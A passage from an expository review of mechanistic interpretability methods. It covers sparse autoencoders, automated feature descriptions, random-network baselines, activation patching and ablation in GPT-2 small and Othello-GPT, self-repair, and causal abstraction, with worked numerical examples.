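| Activation | Strengths of speech and music | Penalty (λ = 1) | Strengths of remixed features | Penalty (λ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
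| (5, 0) | 5 and 0 | 5 | 3 and 4 | 7 |
| (3, 4) | 3 and 4 | 7 | 5 and 0 | 5 |

The penalty favours the original features if most clips contain only speech, but it favours the blend if speech and music usually occur together in the proportion 3 to 4. (The ban on negative strengths also favours the original features, since the remixed pair would need a negative strength to reconstruct pure music.) So the penalty picks features according to how often things occur together in the data. These features are also the network's own variables only if the network uses variables that are rarely active together, and we can't determine from the loss whether it does.

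*Methodological disaster zone*, a 2026 rap song about interpretability with long explanatory notes, points out that the penalty can also be the same whether a concept occupies one feature or several. For example, one feature with strength 5 gets the same penalty as two copies of it with strengths 2 and 3.

Korznikov and colleagues tested how much this matters by making artificial activations from known features. Each activation had 100 numbers and combined about 20 of 3,200 possible features, some much more common than others. They tested four kinds of sparse autoencoder, each set to the correct number of features and sparsity. One kind recovered 43% of the true features and the other three only 7% to 9%, almost all of them the most common ones. The reconstruction score could not be used to tell them apart, because all four explained about 71% of the variance. In an easier setting, where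 all features were equally common, the best kind recovered 99.9%. Sparse autoencoders can therefore find the true features, but nobody has a list of a real language model's true features to check the results against.

This is underspecification again, even though the network's internals are now visible. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes it as the main weakness of methods that predict from recordings, and says the usual remedy is to allow fewer kinds of explanation. Limiting a probe's size does this, as does adding a sparsity penalty. But each limit assumes something about how the network stores information, and a good fit doesn't confirm that assumption. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) reports that ordinary sparse autoencoders and ones trained to match known concepts both reconstructed activations well, although the ordinary ones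 matched those concepts less closely.

### Automatic descriptions

73,728 features are too many to interpret by hand, so researchers have language models describe them. In the version that Korznikov and colleagues used, a model receives up to 15 of the passages that activate a feature most strongly and writes a short description, such as "sentiment terms". A second model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of passages that the second model classifies correctly. In a variant called fuzzing, researchers mark certain words in each passage, and the model predicts whether those words activate the feature. EleutherAI, a research group, estimated that describing 1.5 million features of GPT-2 costs about $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

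A high score shows that the description lets someone predict when the feature is active on text like the test text. It doesn't show whether or how later layers use the feature. It may not even identify the right description. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) lists a feature from layer 8 of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The feature's automatically generated description is about economic concepts, development and business, but in all three of its top examples the feature is active on the word "Development", in phrases like "Economic Development Authority". Randomly chosen passages would rarely distinguish a feature for economics from a feature for that one word.

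### Readings from random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain whose activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. These matches occurred by chance, because the analysis tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeats the exercise on BERT, an early transformer, with all its weights randomized. The experimenters ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through it and averaged the token vectors of each sentence. At each layer, they checked whether any of the main directions in which these averages varied correlated with the sentiment of the sentence. Several did at the usual 5% level, without a correction for multiple tests, and a simple probe predicted sentiment better than chance.

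The correction would probably remove the correlations, but not the result of a larger test, which used 1,000 sentences, the real trained BERT and 100 random versions of it. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random networks. A random network still gives "terrible" a different vector from "wonderful", and its layers scramble this difference without erasing it. The information the probes detected was present in the activations, but it came from the input words.

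BERT may still do something with sentiment. Averaging over a sentence discards word order, which is much of what a trained network could add, and the trained network's advantage grew in the later layers, though not enough to be significant. Two other experiments found a clearer difference between trained and random networks. Probes identified parts of speech better from BERT's middle layers than from the random versions. In Pythia-160m, a small open model, probes for the latitude and longitude of places already had a fit (R²) of about 0.45 on the word vectors, before the first layer. Random layers lowered the fit to about 0.38, while the trained layers raised it slightly. Training helped, but much less than a comparison with guessing would suggest.

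Heap and colleagues put sparse autoencoders through a similar test. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and trained autoencoders on the activations at many layers, for several versions of each model:

- the normal trained model
- the model as it was before training
- the trained model with its weights replaced by random ones of similar size, either including or excluding the word vectors
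- a control in which every occurrence of a word got a fresh random vector, so that nothing about the word survived

For each autoencoder, they took 100 features at random, had a language model describe them, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. The random versions were also closer to the trained model than to the control on measures of reconstruction. One explanation is that random layers preserve sparse structure in their input. If x is a sum of a few features a₁f₁ + a₂f₂, multiplying it by any matrix W gives a₁(Wf₁) + a₂(Wf₂), so the features keep their strengths but point in new directions. Real layers also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations random networks with such steps seemed to keep this structure or even sharpen it.

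Features from random networks tended to be active on a single word, such as "trainers", "papers" or "tasks", while features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. Some of these broad features still had accurate descriptions. The average score did not reflect this difference because one-word features are the easiest to describe.

### Replies and later comparisons

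Heap and colleagues first circulated their paper as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. They later changed the title to attribute the result to the metrics, which fits the evidence better, and they say that sparse autoencoders may well capture something in trained models that random ones lack. A forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, summarises replies from other researchers, who accepted the results but attributed them partly to how the descriptions were written and scored. However, researchers at Anthropic had found in 2023 that description scores distinguished a trained one-layer transformer from a random one, and Heap and colleagues also saw a gap in their smallest models. Another team, working with chess games, had recovered much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random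 ones.

In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained language model and made parts of the autoencoder random. In one version, the feature directions stayed close to a random starting point. The descriptions of its features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for a fully trained autoencoder. In another architecture, the same restriction lowered the share of variance explained only from 0.85 to 0.79. When the directions were fixed at random, a single well-chosen feature could still predict a concept such as sentiment or topic as well as in a trained autoencoder (with an accuracy of 0.70 at one sparsity level), because among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

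Directions kept "close to a random starting point" could still learn a lot, because each could turn by up to about 37 degrees in a space of 2,304 dimensions. Training could therefore supply as much as 36% of each direction's squared length. When the directions were completely fixed, the variance explained fell to 0.58. Training therefore improves these autoencoders, but the description score barely reflects the improvement.

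In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) scored the same autoencoder five times with different random choices. The description score averaged 0.839, with a standard deviation of only 0.004. The score is repeatable, but it mostly measures how easy the features are to describe.

### Uses of readings

Reading activations can show that a layer contains certain information. If a simple probe predicts tense from a layer on new sentences, and memorising can't explain its success, then that layer carries information about tense. This doesn't show whether the network put the information there, though the comparison with random networks helps to answer that. A failed probe proves less, because the information may be present in a form the probe can't detect, as with the linear probe and the pairs program.

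Monitoring requires only that a model's activations contain the relevant information. For example, an alarm can use them to detect a home address in a message whether or not the model uses the address. The interpretability company Goodfire has deployed probes on sparse autoencoder features in production with the Japanese company Rakuten to detect personally identifiable information. But such an alarm depends on correlations in its training data. Joshi and colleagues cite several cases in which probes, including ones built on sparse autoencoder features, failed when the data changed, so an operator has to keep checking the alarm against new labelled examples.

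Reading activations can also narrow down which features to test for an effect on the output. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026), which investigates where multilingual models settle on the language of their answer, uses sparse autoencoders with tens of thousands of features. Only a few hundred are active on any one activation, so only those need testing. However, the features don't capture the autoencoder's reconstruction error, x − x̂. If the model represents its choice of language there, changing features one by one will not find it.

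## What do experiments that change activations show?

A probe or a sparse autoencoder can suggest where a language model stores a piece of information. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers change the activations there and let the rest of the computation run. Much of what they know about these experiments, including how the results can mislead, comes from one easy task and one small model, GPT-2 small.

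Given the text "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) called this task indirect object identification in *Interpretability in the Wild*, because Mary, who receives the drink, is the indirect object. A simple way to solve it is to find all the names, drop any name that occurs twice and output the one that is left.

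Before a model computes probabilities, it gives every token a score called a logit. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, the first token is eᵈ times as probable. Over 100,000 sentences of this kind, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of the sentences, although the right name's average probability was 49%, since other words can also follow "to". *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of 79.7% for the same model, perhaps because it used a stricter measure of success or different sentences.

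### Ablation, patching and steering

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The crudest way is to set its output to zero, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later parts of the network may rely on the component's usual average. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results, so they replaced the component's output with its average over similar sentences with three unrelated names, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". If an attention head passes on a name, this average keeps the information that it is a name but removes which name it is.

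Activation patching instead replaces an activation with its value on another specific input. An experimenter might run the model on the sentence about Mary and John, but replace one head's output with the output it produces when the two names are swapped. If the model now gives "John" a higher probability than "Mary", something in that replacement output was enough to reverse their order.

Steering adds αv to the activation, where v is a vector and α is a strength that the experimenter chooses. The vector is often the difference between the average activations on two sets of prompts, such as requests that a model refuses and requests that it answers. A vector that makes the model refuse more often can be used to control refusals. But Joshi and colleagues point out that it may mix several concepts and that other vectors may work equally well, so it need not match any variable that the model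 uses.

Let m(x) be the logit difference on prompt x, and let h be the activation the experimenter changes. Each method estimates the average of a different quantity over a set of prompts.

| Method | New value of h | Quantity to average |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | zero, or an average h̄ | m(x) − m(x, do(h := h̄)) |
| Activation patching | h(x′), from another prompt x′ | m(x, do(h := h(x′))) − m(x) |
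| Steering | h + αv | m(x, do(h := h + αv)) − m(x) |

*The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2024) calls such a difference an indirect effect, because it treats the prompt as acting on the output through h. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) calls it the total effect of h, because the change can affect every later component. It contrasts this with the direct effect, for which the experimenter holds all other components at their values from the original run. A head that adds "Mary" straight to the residual stream has a large direct effect on the answer. A head that only changes where later heads attend has little or no direct effect, but it can have a large total effect.

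### Tracing a circuit backwards

A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections said to produce a given behaviour. Wang and colleagues searched for one for this task by starting at the output and working back through the layers. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that sends the new value only along chosen routes. For each of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads, they replaced the head's direct input to the final prediction with its output on a sentence with three unrelated names, and measured how much the logit difference fell.

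Three heads in late layers, which the team called Name Mover heads, attended mainly to "Mary" and seemed to copy whichever name they attended to. When the team simulated full attention to a name, that name was among the top five predictions more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lowered the score of the name they attended to.

Path patching then identified four earlier heads that cause the Name Movers to attend to "Mary" and not to "John". These four heads attend to the second "John" and reduce the Name Movers' attention to that name. They depend in turn on heads that detect the repetition when the model processes the second "John".

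The heads that detect the repetition could be passing on the repeated name or its position in the sentence. To find out which, the team patched in outputs from sentences that differed in only one of these respects. Changing only the position lowered the logit difference at least 88% as much as patching the four later heads did, while changing only the name had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on where the repeated name first occurred rather than the name itself.

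The full circuit has 26 heads and keeps 87% of the logit difference when the team ablates all the other heads. It leaves out the feed-forward layers, which the team did not analyse, but the model failed at the task when the team removed all of those layers except the first.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to work out how to make the model fail. If the model rules out whichever name appears twice, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. So they inserted an extra sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. The model then gave "John" a higher probability than "Mary" in 23.4% of cases, compared with 0.4% when the extra sentence repeated "John" instead. This supports their account, although they acknowledge that someone could have thought of such sentences without knowing the circuit.

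### Changing the board in Othello-GPT

Researchers had to work out which variables the network might use in the indirect object task, but a board game offers an obvious candidate, the position of the pieces. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of moves, without the board positions. Its top prediction for the next move was illegal only 0.01% of the time.

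The team first trained probes to read the state of each square from the activations. Probes with a hidden layer had error rates as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% on a network with random weights. To test whether the network used this information, the team kept the list of moves the same but adjusted the activations until the probe's output for one square changed, for example from a white disc to a black one. If the network uses the board state to predict moves, its predictions should now be legal on the altered board.

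The team tested this on 1,000 positions and counted an error for each legal move the network missed and each illegal one it included. Judged against the altered board, the network's predictions averaged 2.68 errors without the intervention and 0.12 with it. On another 1,000 boards, which no sequence of legal moves can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so the network can't have memorized what usually follows them.

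The team had to repeat the change at every layer from the fourth to the last. In one example, when they changed a disc at only one layer, the next layer changed it back because it still had access to information from the earlier moves. So the experiment shows that the board state can control the predictions if an experimenter reimposes it at each of these layers.

Earlier linear probes for whether a disc was black or white had error rates above 20% on this network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the network instead records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The colour depends on both this and whose turn it is, and no weighted sum of the two can give it, just as none can compute the parity of two bits. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" were more than 99% accurate from the end of the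 fourth layer. Researchers could then change the network's representation of the board by adding a vector to its activations, which is a form of steering.

*MetaOthello*, a 2026 study, trained small transformers on several variants of Othello at once. Probes trained on one variant could be used to change the model's representation of the board in another almost as well as that variant's own probes. The probes' directions therefore seem to reflect a representation of the board that the variants share, rather than the move patterns of one game.

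### One rule or many

The intervention shows that the board state influences the predicted moves, but not how the network works out the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from 2024, argues that the network uses many separate rules, each for a small part of the board, whereas a programmer would write one general rule for each step and apply it everywhere.

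One such rule covers three squares in a row. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, the rule marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's. The rule is sometimes wrong, and later layers then correct the error. The report also counted 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, and found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) fitted a small decision tree to each neuron to predict its activation from a few yes-or-no questions about the board. For 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5, the tree explained more than 70% of the variation. The network still found legal moves well when the team replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but its performance fell sharply when they removed the neurons.

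Singh and colleagues also tested whether the neurons do the specific jobs that the trees describe. For each square, they chose two patterns that each make a move there legal, and ablated the neurons linked to the first. On squares away from the centre, the move lost at least 99% of its probability in 7.7% of positions where only the first pattern was present, but in 0.76% where only the second was. So the neurons seem to support the patterns that the trees assign to them. But in more than 90% of the targeted cases the move kept more than 1% of its probability, and Singh and colleagues conclude that there are other mechanisms they haven't found. Other research has found circuits that track changes of ownership across the whole board, which don't fit a description in terms of local rules.

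The evidence therefore favours many local rules along with some broader mechanisms, though the results in the 2024 report don't rule out that the network also contains one compact algorithm. A commenter on that report suggested that the architecture may discourage one. The natural method is to update the board from the previous move, but a transformer completes its record of that board only in its later layers, and the earlier layers processing the current move can't use it.

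### Backup heads and self-repair

Many local rules can support the same legal move, so removing some of them often changes little. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues ablated all three Name Mover heads in GPT-2 small at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Other heads, which normally contribute little to the answer, had started to copy "Mary" to the output. Of the eight Backup Name Movers the team listed, four already behaved much like Name Movers before the ablation. The other four did not, and one of them, for example, paid more attention to the first "John".

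Wang and colleagues guessed that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so favors networks with backup parts. McGrath and colleagues then found the same effect in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave the model prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" and replaced the output of one attention layer with its output on other prompts. In their examples, a later attention layer then contributed more to the right answer. Some feed-forward layers that normally lower the leading answer's logit also lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The team named the first response the Hydra effect, after the mythical monster that grows new heads to replace a severed one.

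In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) measured self-repair of single heads on ordinary text by comparing a head's direct effect with the result of ablating it. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the right token's logit, but ablating it lowers that logit by only 0.2, self-repair has restored 0.3. They found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the right token's logit even rose after the ablation.

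Some of this repair comes from rescaling rather than from a backup component. Just before the final prediction, the model divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains. For example, if the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head supplies 0.5, and rescaling amplifies the rest by 2%, the new logit is 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a loss of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair they measured. Researchers still don't know why models repair themselves at all, given that nobody removes heads in normal use.

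### Enough to change the answer, but not needed for it

Overdetermination occurs when several internal pathways are each enough to produce the same behaviour, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes it as the main weakness of causal methods. Suppose a version of the parity program keeps two identical tallies and answers 1 if either of them is 1. On a string with an even number of ones, both tallies end at 0, and setting one of them to 1 changes the answer. On a string with an odd number of ones, both tallies end at 1, and setting the same tally to 0 does not change the answer. That tally is therefore sufficient to produce the answer 1 but not necessary, and an experimenter who ran only the first test might mistake it for the whole mechanism.

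If the program answered 1 only when both tallies were 1, the results would be reversed. Setting one tally to 0 would change the answer from 1 to 0, but if both tallies were 0, setting just one to 1 would leave the answer at 0. Joshi and colleagues therefore recommend testing in both directions, by patching a component's normal activation into a run that fails and a disrupted activation into a run that succeeds. Even then, an experimenter has to change both tallies at once to see directly that they back each other up. Nobody can try every combination of components in a network. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three, and larger models have far more.

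Backup heads also make it harder to say what "important" means. GPT-2 small can answer "Mary" without its Name Movers, so they aren't necessary, although they do most of the copying when no one intervenes on the model. Similarly, suppose an assassin shoots someone while a colleague waits in case he misses. The victim would have died even if the first assassin hadn't fired, but the first assassin's shot still killed him. McGrath and colleagues raise this problem for language models and suggest that philosophical theories of actual causation might help with it. In practice, one can report both the direct effect, which measures what a component contributed in the actual run, and the total effect, which measures how much the output depends on the component once the others have changed in response.

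### Dormant pathways and unnatural activations

Researchers often patch only part of an activation, such as the part along one direction, because a whole vector carries many kinds of information. Makelov and colleagues (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, warned that such a patch can produce the expected output through a pathway the network doesn't normally use. A tiny network with three hidden units illustrates the problem. On an input x, the units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, so the network returns x. The first unit has no influence on the output, and the second could influence it but is always 0.

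Suppose a researcher patches along the direction (1, 1, 0), from the input 5 into a run on the input 1. The original values are (1, 0, 1), and their component along this direction is (0.5, 0.5, 0). For the input 5, the component is (2.5, 2.5, 0). After the swap, the units hold (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The network now gives the same output as it would for the input 5, even though the third unit, which normally carries the information, still holds 1. The patch worked by using a difference in the first unit, which has no effect on the output, to activate the second unit, which is normally inactive.

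Makelov and colleagues reported such illusions in the indirect object task and in factual recall. They also described a successful case in the indirect object task, where earlier work on the circuit had shown where to look. In a 2024 reply, Wu and colleagues objected that the definition of an illusion was too broad because it could also include explanations that most people would find intuitive and desirable. They attributed the reported cases to the way Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

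Both sides accept that a patch can succeed for the wrong reason, but they disagree about how to recognise this in a network whose normal pathways nobody knows. In the small example the warning sign is easy to see, because the second unit takes the value 2, which it never does on real inputs. Checking for such values is especially important for a direction optimised to change the output, like the sentiment direction in Pythia-1.4b, because it may work through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

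*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant et al., 2025) found that common interventions often move activations away from the values they naturally take. Some of these shifts are harmless because they don't affect later layers, but others can activate hidden pathways and change the model's behaviour. The paper proposes training interventions to keep activations closer to their natural values.

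Ablation can also produce unnatural activations. Rushing and Nanda removed one head in Pythia-160m on the tokens where it mattered most, and measured how often this made the final rescaling amplify everything else. It did so for 90.66% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on unrelated text, 98.75% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. For another head, zero ablation sometimes raised the logit of the right token even though the head had been helping, so the choice of replacement can even change the direction of the result.

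### Finding a fact and editing it

In 2022, Meng and colleagues tried to find where a model stores a fact and then change the fact there. To find the place, they used a form of patching called causal tracing. They added noise to the words naming a subject, such as "the Eiffel Tower", so that the model could no longer give the right answer. Then they restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Restoring activations in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect, and the team developed a method that edits the weights of such a layer to replace one fact with another.

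*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase et al., 2023) found that tracing results gave essentially no help in choosing which layer to edit when overwriting a fact. Edits often worked in layers where tracing had found little. This can happen because the two procedures estimate different things. Tracing measures the effect of restoring an activation during one run. Editing changes weights and so affects every later run, and a new association can override an old one from a place where the old one was never stored.

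Makelov and colleagues later offered a more specific explanation, linking such edits to the dormant pathways that produce illusions in patching. Joshi and colleagues cite evidence that edited facts can revert when someone rephrases the question, and that several edits don't combine reliably. But localisation can still help if it identifies the right components. In *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024), Guo and colleagues found that edits to the components that look up a fact held up better when the format of the question changed than edits to components chosen mainly for their effect on the output.

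### Can anyone check a counterfactual?

Joshi and colleagues hold that claims about what a model would have done on a particular prompt remain largely unverifiable. This seems too strict for changes to single activations at temperature zero, because a researcher can make the change and run the model again, as with the film review.

Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". They ask what it would have answered if its fifth layer had held the activations it has for "The Colosseum is in". McGrath and colleagues treat the prompt as the only outside condition in such a model, so patching in those activations gives the answer for this prompt. An average over many prompts would not give that answer, because the effect of removing an attention head varies so much from one token to the next.

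Joshi and colleagues are right that researchers must say what stays fixed. For example, researchers might ask whether GPT-2 small would still have preferred "Mary" if the Name Movers had carried no information about names. If the other heads can change in response, the backup heads compensate and the answer will usually be yes. If researchers hold the other heads at their original values, the preference will be much weaker and may disappear. Both experiments can be run exactly, but they test different things.

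Questions about concepts are harder to answer. For example, would the model have answered "John" if it had taken "Mary" to be the repeated name? An experimenter who changed the name that the early heads detected would see almost no effect, while one who changed the position they pass on would see a large effect. Both could confirm their results by rerunning the model, but that wouldn't show which change amounts to taking "Mary" to be the repeated name. To settle that, they would need a rule for translating the heads' activations into a statement about which name is repeated, and a reason to accept that rule over others.

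## When does a network carry out a given algorithm?

Reading activations as statements about names requires a translation rule. Philosophers had already faced a more general version of this problem when they asked what makes a physical object run one program rather than another. Nothing in a pocket calculator's circuits is labelled "7", so someone has to specify which voltages represent which numbers. If any assignment is allowed, saying that an object runs a given program means very little.

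### Putnam's rock

In 1988 the philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton, a machine with a finite list of states and a fixed rule for which state follows which. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, illustrates the argument with a rock and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from its surroundings keep changing it slightly. So one can call its conditions in the seven minutes from 12:00 to 12:07 s₁ to s₇, and let A mean "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" and B mean "s₂, s₄ or s₆". Under this translation the rock goes through ABABABA, as the automaton does. Putnam concluded that having a mind can't consist in running the right program, since rocks would then have minds too.

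Some critics complain that "s₁, s₃, s₅ or s₇" is not a natural state. Chalmers thinks this complaint is hard to make precise. He argues instead that a machine that implements the automaton must go from A to B whenever it is in A, including in circumstances that never came up. If someone had warmed the rock at 12:03, its next condition might not have counted as B. And if the automaton also has a rule that C leads to D, but the run never reaches C, Putnam's translation doesn't specify which condition of the rock would be C.

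But Chalmers repairs Putnam's argument to show that this requirement isn't strict enough. Suppose the object contains a clock, which goes through its states reliably whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. The clock makes the transitions reliable, and the unused dial settings can stand for the states the run never reached. Any object with both parts therefore implements every automaton that takes no input. To implement an automaton with inputs and outputs, an object with a dial needs only to record its inputs and give the right outputs.

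This standard gives a strange result for the parity task. Imagine a program that stores the bits it reads and, at the end, looks up the answer for the whole list in a table. Someone can translate every stored list with an odd number of ones as "the tally is 1" and every other list as "the tally is 0". After each new bit, the longer list translates into the correct new tally. By this standard the program keeps a running tally, even though the translator does all the counting.

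Chalmers's remedy uses automata whose states have several components, each with its own rule for how it depends on the others. He requires each component to correspond to a separate region of the object. The causal relations among the regions must then match those among the components, and few objects meet that condition for a complicated program. This requirement helps less with the tally, which has only one component.

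### Intervening and translating

Causal abstraction turns Chalmers's idea into an exact test. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, one with many variables and one with few. They use two translations. The first, τ, turns the values of the network's variables into values of the algorithm's variables. The second, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

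τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here Lᵢ is the network with the intervention in place, and "Run" gives the values of all the variables once the computation has finished. The equation holds if intervening on the network, running it and translating the result (the left side) gives the same values as translating the intervention, making it in the algorithm and running that (the right side). Choosing an input counts as an intervention, so the network and the algorithm must also give the same answers when only the input is set.

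The leftover tally in the table program fails this test under the obvious translation, because flipping it doesn't change the program's answer.

In the simplest case, researchers assign each variable of the algorithm its own group of activations and specify which of the group's values correspond to each value of the variable. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) shows that every such translation amounts to ignoring some of the network's variables, merging others into groups, and treating different values of a group as the same.

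These tests usually use an interchange intervention, which is activation patching with a matching swap in the algorithm. The network processes one input, the base, with some of its activations replaced by those from another input, the source. After the swap, the algorithm's output is a definite prediction of the network's answer for that pair of inputs. Researchers check whether the network gives that answer, whereas in the patching experiments on GPT-2 small they mostly measured how far the answer moved.

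### A network small enough to check

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate the definition with a task from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of objects and has to say whether the pairs are alike in this respect: either both contain matching objects or neither does. Humans and chimpanzees can learn this, but other primates and pigeons have not managed it. With four inputs that are each 0 or 1, the question is whether (x₁ equals x₂) equals (x₃ equals x₄). The natural algorithm has three variables besides the inputs:

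- B₁, which is true if x₁ equals x₂
- B₂, which is true if x₃ equals x₄
- C, the answer, which is true if B₁ equals B₂

The network has two layers of four hidden units and one output. Each unit adds up its inputs with certain weights and then applies the function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Its designers chose the weights by hand, so that the units compute the following:

- First layer: h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄), h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)
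- Second layer: k₁ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄), k₂ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄ − h₁ − h₂), k₃ = ReLU(h₁ + h₂), k₄ = ReLU(h₃ + h₄)
- Output: y = ReLU(k₁ + k₂ − 0.99k₃ − 0.99k₄)

Under the translation, B₁ is true when h₁ equals h₂, B₂ is true when h₃ equals h₄, and C is true when y is 0. The translation does not use the second layer.

In this example, the base is (1, 0, 1, 1) and the source is (0, 0, 0, 1). The experimenter swaps B₂ by copying h₃ and h₄ from the source run into the base run.

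| | Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | Source (0, 0, 0, 1) | Base with h₃ and h₄ from source |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄ | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 1, 0, 0, 1 |
| k₁, k₂, k₃, k₄ | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 |
| y | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Network's answer, translated | false | false | true |
| B₁, B₂ in the algorithm | false, true | true, false | false, false |
| C in the algorithm | false | false | true |

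In the ordinary base run, only the second pair matches, so the algorithm returns "false", and the network's output of 0.01 also translates as "false". After the swap, B₁ and B₂ are both false in the algorithm. Because they are equal, it returns "true", and the network's output drops to 0, which also translates as "true". The base and source inputs both give "false" without the swap, so the swap can't have produced "true" just by copying the source's output.

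The network agrees with the algorithm after every swap of B₁, B₂ or both, because the second layer depends on the first only through the sums h₁ + h₂ and h₃ + h₄. Each sum is 0 if its pair matches and 1 if it doesn't, whichever input it came from. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues provide code that checks the match for a larger version, with three shapes in place of 0 and 1, across 531,441 combinations of a base and two sources.

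(With inputs of 0 and 1, the network could do without k₃ and k₄. They matter for other numbers. On the input (3, 0, 1, 0), neither pair matches, so the answer should be "true". But k₁ + k₂ is 2, which would translate as "false" if the last two terms didn't bring the output down to 0.)

The match holds only for activations that some input can produce. On every input, at least one of h₁ and h₂ is 0. Suppose an experimenter sets both to 5 while x₃ and x₄ are equal. Under the translation, B₁ is true because h₁ equals h₂, so the algorithm returns "true". But the sum h₁ + h₂ is now 10, so the network's output is 0.1, which means "false". Geiger, Harding and Icard exclude such cases by restricting this kind of abstraction to values that arise on actual inputs.

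### Learning a rotation

Trained networks rarely give each variable its own units. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that computes "p and q", where p and q are each 0 or 1. The network's weights rotate the point (p, q) by 20 degrees, and its two hidden units hold the coordinates of the rotated point. The network answers "true" if the coordinates add up to more than 1.8, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

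Suppose a researcher guesses that the first hidden unit stands for p. The hidden units are (−0.34, 0.94) on the base input (0, 1) and (0.60, 1.28) on the source input (1, 1). Copying p from the source should give "1 and 1", which is true. But copying the first hidden unit gives (0.60, 0.94), whose sum is 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

The guess fails because each hidden unit mixes p and q. If the researcher first rotates the hidden values back by 20 degrees, they become (0, 1) and (1, 1), and one coordinate depends only on p. Copying that coordinate gives (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), which sums to 1.88, and the network outputs "true" as predicted.

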